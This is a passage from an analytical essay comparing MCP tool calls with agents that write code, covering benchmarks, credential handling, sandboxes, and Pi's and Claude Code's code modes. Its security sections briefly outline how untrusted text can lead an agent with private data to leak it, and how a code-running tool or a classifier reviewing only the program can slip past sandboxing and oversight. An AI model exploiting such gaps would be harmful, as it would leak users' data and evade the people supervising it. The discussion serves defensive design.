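The results are more mixed for chains of calls, where Ronacher's argument should be strongest. Patel and colleagues report that code was 18.8 points ahead on chains of 12 or more calls. Over all chain lengths, though, six models did better with code, seven did worse and one tied. The benchmark's tools were also dummies that returned their inputs, so the model had to work out each intermediate value itself. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a program can pass real results from one tool to the next.

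Rai (2026) tested that more directly in *Beyond Plain MCP*, using 42 simulated tools for things like billing and customer support and checking whether each task had really been done. Code raised the success rate from 86% to 99% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B and from 36% to 56% for another, Nemotron-3-Nano. A third model, Gemma-4-26B, rose from 87% to 89%, a difference small enough to be chance.

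These gains depended on telling the model what each tool returns, because a model writing a script has to handle results it hasn't seen yet, while a model calling tools one at a time sees each result before using it. When Rai removed that information, Gemma's success fell to 66% and Nemotron's to 16%, well below what they had achieved with ordinary MCP calls. Qwen hardly needed the information.

A reader had similarly objected in July that generated code for unfamiliar services is prone to errors. Ronacher replied that giving models a language they knew worked better even for custom tools. In August he conceded that this approach worked "not quite as well" with unfamiliar code, but pointed out that a model can use ordinary Python functions to inspect what is available. Rai's results suggest that Ronacher and the reader were each right about some models.

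Code also does less well when the next step depends on judgement. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ten real MCP servers. Quality was similar on most tasks, and code took far fewer turns. Code suited calculations, unit conversions and jobs where one result leads to many independent lookups. Calling tools step by step sometimes worked better for summarizing Wikipedia or Reddit, or for deciding which results were relevant. On some tasks that spanned three servers, the model's program left out a branch it needed. An agent working step by step could notice and adapt, but the code-writing agent had to write the whole program again.

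The test by Yang and colleagues comes closest to Ronacher's August design because its single code-running tool was an MCP tool that kept its state between calls. This tool cost more than the usual tools in only one combination, Claude Code working on existing software projects, where the agent produced 40% more output. Without an editing tool, the agent had to write a script for every change to a file, and the extra cost grew with the size of the change.

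## Credentials, sandboxes and MCP support in Pi

In his July 2025 post, Ronacher argued that people shouldn't use MCP in its current form even for specialised tasks outside programming, because code is better at combining operations there too. But an agent needs permission to use a service before it can combine that service's operations, and he didn't discuss in the post how the agent should log in.

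### Logging in to a service

In a 2026 talk published by the software company Posit, its vice president of engineering, Neal Richardson, described a case where logging in was the main obstacle. Richardson wanted to paste a link to a customer's support ticket into Claude Code and ask what had gone wrong. The tickets were in Zendesk, which requires a login, and Richardson didn't want a password or an API key (a secret string that gives a program access to a service) in the model's context. So Claude wrote a small MCP server that holds the credentials and connects to Zendesk. The agent has access only to a few tools, such as one that takes a ticket number and returns the ticket.

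Richardson's Zendesk key also allows bulk deletion of tickets. The server has no tool for that, so the agent can't use the key to delete anything. Many of the servers Richardson runs in production have only read-only tools.

Hosting the server remotely also means that nobody has to keep a Zendesk key on their own machine. Each user logs in through a browser using OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access without handing over a password, and the user's application receives a short-lived token. Richardson gives a colleague access by sending a web address, and everyone gets the new version when a tool changes. The server also works in the Claude desktop application, so people who don't program can use it. Some of Richardson's agents deliberately have no shell, so they can't run command-line tools.

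Posit sells a platform that can host MCP servers, so it has a commercial interest in MCP. But Richardson doesn't recommend MCP for everything, and tells some agents to use gh and never GitHub's MCP server.

Willison (2026) quotes a shorter version of the argument from Sean Lynch, who wrote on Hacker News that MCP's real value over skills and command-line tools is "isolating the auth flow outside of the agent's context window". Lynch added that the ideal MCP might be only a login gateway for a service's API. This concedes a lot to Ronacher, because an agent could then write ordinary code against the API without MCP's tool definitions.

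In *My comment on MCP was always a bad idea?*, Willison agrees that a terminal agent with unrestricted internet access has almost no reason to use MCP. He defends MCP for more cautious set-ups, where people want to choose which services an agent can reach, keep API keys away from it, let users connect new services easily, and log what it does.

David Cramer, a co-founder of Sentry, built its MCP server. In *MCP Is Not Good Yet*, Cramer (2025) recommends remote servers with OAuth for most business software, because the company running the service can then fix bugs and tighten security centrally. He got a first version of Sentry's server working in a couple of days, but had more trouble with the applications that connected to it. Their support for logins was uneven, and some broke often.

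A command-line tool can keep a key out of the context too. Once someone has logged in with gh, the model only has to write gh commands. However, the agent's shell and gh usually run under the same account on the same machine, so the agent may still be able to read the stored key. A remote MCP server keeps the service's key on another machine. MCP's advantage is largest for remote servers, and for services whose command-line tools are poor or don't exist.

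Ronacher had run into this himself. In a December 2025 footnote, he says he had added and removed the servers for Linear (an issue tracker) and Sentry, mostly because of trouble with authentication and both services' weak command-line tools. These reasons could apply to adding or removing the servers, but weak command-line tools only make sense as a reason for adding them. He could later replace Sentry's server with a skill because he is a programmer with an agent to maintain it. Most of the non-developers Richardson has in mind couldn't do that, so the July claim was too broad.

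### What a tool that runs Python adds

The single-tool server that Ronacher proposed in August 2025 runs whatever Python the model sends it. Under the heading "Security Is A Sham", he argued that this isn't dramatically worse than what people already allow, since coding agents run the code they write when they test it. He also saw little point in securing his example server, because it exists to start other programs and could run any shell command anyway.

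He conceded that such a server might remove some of the remaining protection, and said he didn't know how best to secure agents. One idea was to check every request that a program makes to the operating system against a policy, but he doubted that even this would keep working as models became more capable.

Whether he is right depends on what the agent could reach before:

| What the agent already had | What a Python tool adds |
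|---|---|
| A shell on the same machine and under the same account as the server | Almost nothing |
| A shell in a sandbox, with the server outside it | Whatever the server's account can reach beyond the sandbox |
| No shell, only a few tools that read | Everything the server's account can reach |

Ronacher's argument holds for the first row, which describes many programmers' own machines. It fails for Richardson's agents without a shell, because a Python tool would give them the kind of access that leaving out the shell was meant to prevent. Oversight matters as well as reach, since a company may log or review shell commands but not calls to a new tool.

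Ordinary tools can also be dangerous in combination. Richardson borrows Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. A stranger's text can mislead such an agent into sending out the private data. A server with read-only tools can't send anything, but someone may connect the same agent to another server that can. Richardson points out that command-line tools carry the same risk, so people have to assess the whole agent, whichever interface it uses.

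### Code mode at Cloudflare and Anthropic

In July 2025, Ronacher wished he could embed an MCP client in a shell script so that generated code could call remote services. He also thought that combining the strengths of both approaches might require better sandboxes. Within about four months, Cloudflare and Anthropic had both proposed something similar.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, called its version *code mode*. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, described it in September 2025:

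1. The harness collects the tool definitions from the MCP servers and turns them into functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared data types.
2. The model gets descriptions of these functions and a single tool, which runs code.
3. The model writes a program, which runs in a sandbox with no internet access.
4. When the program calls one of the functions, the call goes back to the harness, which adds the access token and forwards the call to the right server.
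5. The model receives only what the program prints.

Varda and Pai argue, much as Ronacher had in August, that models have seen code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. They still see an advantage in using MCP over having the model call APIs directly, even though almost every MCP server wraps an existing API. With MCP, they say, a harness can connect, log in and fetch documentation in the same way for every service, including services its developers have never heard of.

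The program never has the access tokens, so it can't leak them, but it can still misuse the access they give. If a server offers a tool that deletes tickets, a faulty loop could delete many of them before anyone notices.

Varda and Pai call their results striking but give no measurements. In their first version, the descriptions of all the functions still went into the context, so the savings came from the tools' results. Their printed example also gives the content of every tool's output the type "any", so the model can't learn from the type what a tool will return. In Rai's tests, two of three models did much worse at writing scripts when they didn't know what the tools returned. Cloudflare still had code mode on by default by March 2026 in its portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address, according to its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

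Anthropic made its proposal in November 2025. In its example, an agent downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript goes through the model twice, once when it arrives and once when the model copies it into the next call. Anthropic says this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the agent writes code instead, the transcript passes directly from one function to the other.

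Anthropic also stores each tool's definition in a file, so the model can read only the ones it needs. Anthropic says this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, "a time and cost saving of 98.7%", but this is an illustrative example with no named model or reported runs. The time saved would also be smaller than the reduction in tokens, since Google Drive takes just as long to deliver the transcript. Deferred tool loading would also avoid loading most of the definitions. In Chen's test with GitHub's real server, calling the tools from code cut the cost by about a third.

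Code mode may also help with privacy, because the model never has to see the transcript. Anthropic suggests that a harness could replace names and email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them, and put the real ones back when the program passes the data to another tool. It admits that running model-written code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, thought the design was sound but noted that Anthropic had published no code to run it.

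### Why Pi added MCP

When Ronacher praised Pi in January 2026, he wrote that its lack of MCP support was "not a lazy omission". If Pi can't do something, the user is supposed to ask it to extend itself. Pi can write a new tool, reload and test it within one session. MCP fitted badly with this approach because most model providers required its tools to be loaded at the start of a session. Anyone who wanted MCP could write an extension or use mcporter.

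Eight months later Pi supported MCP. Earendil admits that MCP could have stayed an extension, as someone had already written one. It gives three reasons for building it in:

- MCP needed an interpreter in which the model could combine tool calls, and Pi needed one for other purposes too.
- Pi had to know whether each tool was for the model to call directly or only for code to call, and an ordinary extension couldn't supply enough information about that.
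- Earendil wanted to influence how people build MCP servers, and thought it could do that better by supporting MCP than by watching from outside.

The interpreter is Codemode. In his October post, Ronacher explains why Pi needed it when it already had bash. Bash can pipe one program into another, but some of an agent's tools aren't programs. To show a model an image, for instance, the harness has to insert the image into the message it sends to the model, and printing the file in a terminal won't do that. The harness also has to start any sub-agent (a second agent that does part of the job). A command-line program could request one from the harness, but Ronacher considers that crude.

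He also objects to where such a program would run. He distinguishes the "brain", which is the harness, from the "hands", the environment where commands run. People trust the harness but may not trust the other environment, which they often put in a sandbox or on a different machine. If the program ran there, code in the less trusted environment would coordinate the harness's tools.

Codemode therefore runs on the harness's side, in its own sandbox. It is a small JavaScript interpreter with limited memory and no access to the network, files or timers, and it can act only by calling tools.

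The sandbox stops generated code from directly touching the harness's own files and network, but it doesn't restrict the tools that the code calls. Bash is one of those tools, and in one of Ronacher's printed sessions the script calls bash to run gh. An agent with both the sandbox and bash can therefore still reach everything that bash could reach before, plus any MCP servers the user has connected.

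Codemode also lets an agent work with longer results. When the model calls bash directly, Pi puts only the last 2,000 lines of output in the context, but a script can receive more. Ronacher says agents now commonly look at 5 to 10 items first, then write a script to process the rest. A script can also save data in the session's transcript for a later script to use.

### The Linear example

Earendil's main demonstration uses Linear, one of the two services whose servers Ronacher had added and dropped in 2025. Someone asked Pi to find the most frustrated people on Earendil's issue tracker. Pi wrote a script that did the following:

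1. It asked Linear's MCP server for up to 250 open issues and got 167.
2. For each issue, it fetched the comments with another MCP call.
3. It had Jev, a model that classifies text, rate the tone of each thread as neutral, mildly frustrated or highly frustrated, with instructions to ignore how serious the bug was.
4. It counted the ratings, ranked the issues that weren't neutral, and returned the counts with those issues' numbers and titles.

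The script worked on four issues at a time. It made one call for the list, 167 for comments and 167 for ratings. The total of 335 matches the log that Earendil printed. Jev rated 156 issues neutral, 11 mildly frustrated and none highly frustrated. The main model read the counts and 11 titles. With ordinary tool calls, all 167 threads would have gone through its context.

Earendil says this happened "without wasting any context at all", though the script and its output take up some. The example is close to what Ronacher asked for in July 2025, when he wanted agents to do bulk work in code and to spread inference over many items and gather the results.

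His worry about reliability still applies, because the script ran inference 167 times. Someone can check the loop by reading the script, but to check the ratings they would have to read some of the threads. Reading the script also shows that it ranks issues, although the user had asked for people.

### What improved in MCP, and what didn't

Earendil says modern MCP is in a much better state than it ever was, but its explanation of what changed names no particular revision. The protocol's own records support the claim, mainly for logging in and running servers:

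- **18 June 2025:** Model Context Protocol (2025) added structured tool results, which a program can read by field name, and specified how servers fit into OAuth.
- **25 November 2025:** The next revision, also recorded by Model Context Protocol (2025), made it easier for applications to find a server's login service and let them ask for further permissions as they need them.
- **28 July 2026:** Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, stricter login checks, and structured results that can be any JSON value. Servers should also now list their tools in a consistent order, so that providers can reuse cached prompts more often. Without sessions, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explains, a company can spread requests over several machines with a simple load balancer.

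The July 2026 revision also introduced a notice period of at least twelve months before a feature is removed from the protocol. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year. This partly meets Ronacher's December 2025 request for a more stable protocol. But the notice period doesn't cover the tools on each server, so Sentry could still change its query syntax without notice and break somebody's skill.

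In August 2025, Ronacher praised MCP for being "stateful out of the box", but one change has since removed that feature. A server that keeps state between calls, such as an open Python session, now has to issue an identifier, which the caller sends back each time.

Composition has improved less. Earendil still considers it the biggest problem with MCP, but mostly blames servers and harnesses. The timing supports this view, since MCP added structured results two weeks before Ronacher's first post, yet many servers still return text that a script can't easily parse. The Linear script worked because Linear's server returned data with named fields, which let the script read the issues and comments directly.

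Cramer's talk helps explain why a developer would choose text. Sentry's API could return enormous amounts of JSON, with the useful parts buried among unrelated fields. Cramer selected the essentials and had the server return them as Markdown, a preference he called unscientific. He couldn't know which model would read the result or what else was in its context. Returning Markdown was reasonable in 2025, when a model usually read every result, but it is harder for a script to process.

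Earendil and Cramer also disagree about what MCP is for. Earendil wants it to be much closer to OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web APIs to programs, while Cramer defines MCP on one of his slides as "Not an OpenAPI Server". When Cramer asked an agent to fix all his bugs, it made about 20 queries to Sentry instead of the one he expected, and he guessed that this cost $5. He concluded that a service should run its own agent and offer that through MCP. Sentry would then decide which calls to make and return one finished result, leaving the user's agent little to combine. This makes sense for a job that Sentry understands better than its users' agents do, but it wouldn't help with a job like Earendil's, which combined one company's issues with another company's classifier.

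### Code Mode in Claude Code

Anthropic built a version of the idea into Claude Code about a year after proposing it. InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026) reported the feature in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode*, the feature is off by default, may change or disappear in any release, and works only in interactive terminal sessions. The examples use Claude Code's built-in tools for running commands and reading and editing files, not MCP servers. Anthropic suggests the feature for changes that repeat across many files, searches that need filtering, and commands that can run at the same time. Codex and OpenClaw, an agent built on Pi, also have experimental code modes.

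Ronacher argued that a person could review a script once and then run it hundreds of times. In Code Mode, Claude typically writes a new program for each task, and Claude Code shows the user the resulting tool calls but hides the program until the user opens it. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the program instead of each tool call. A reviewer who sees only the program doesn't yet know what its searches will return. In Anthropic's example, the program raises a retry limit in whichever file a search lists first, so the user has to look at the edit to see which file it changed.
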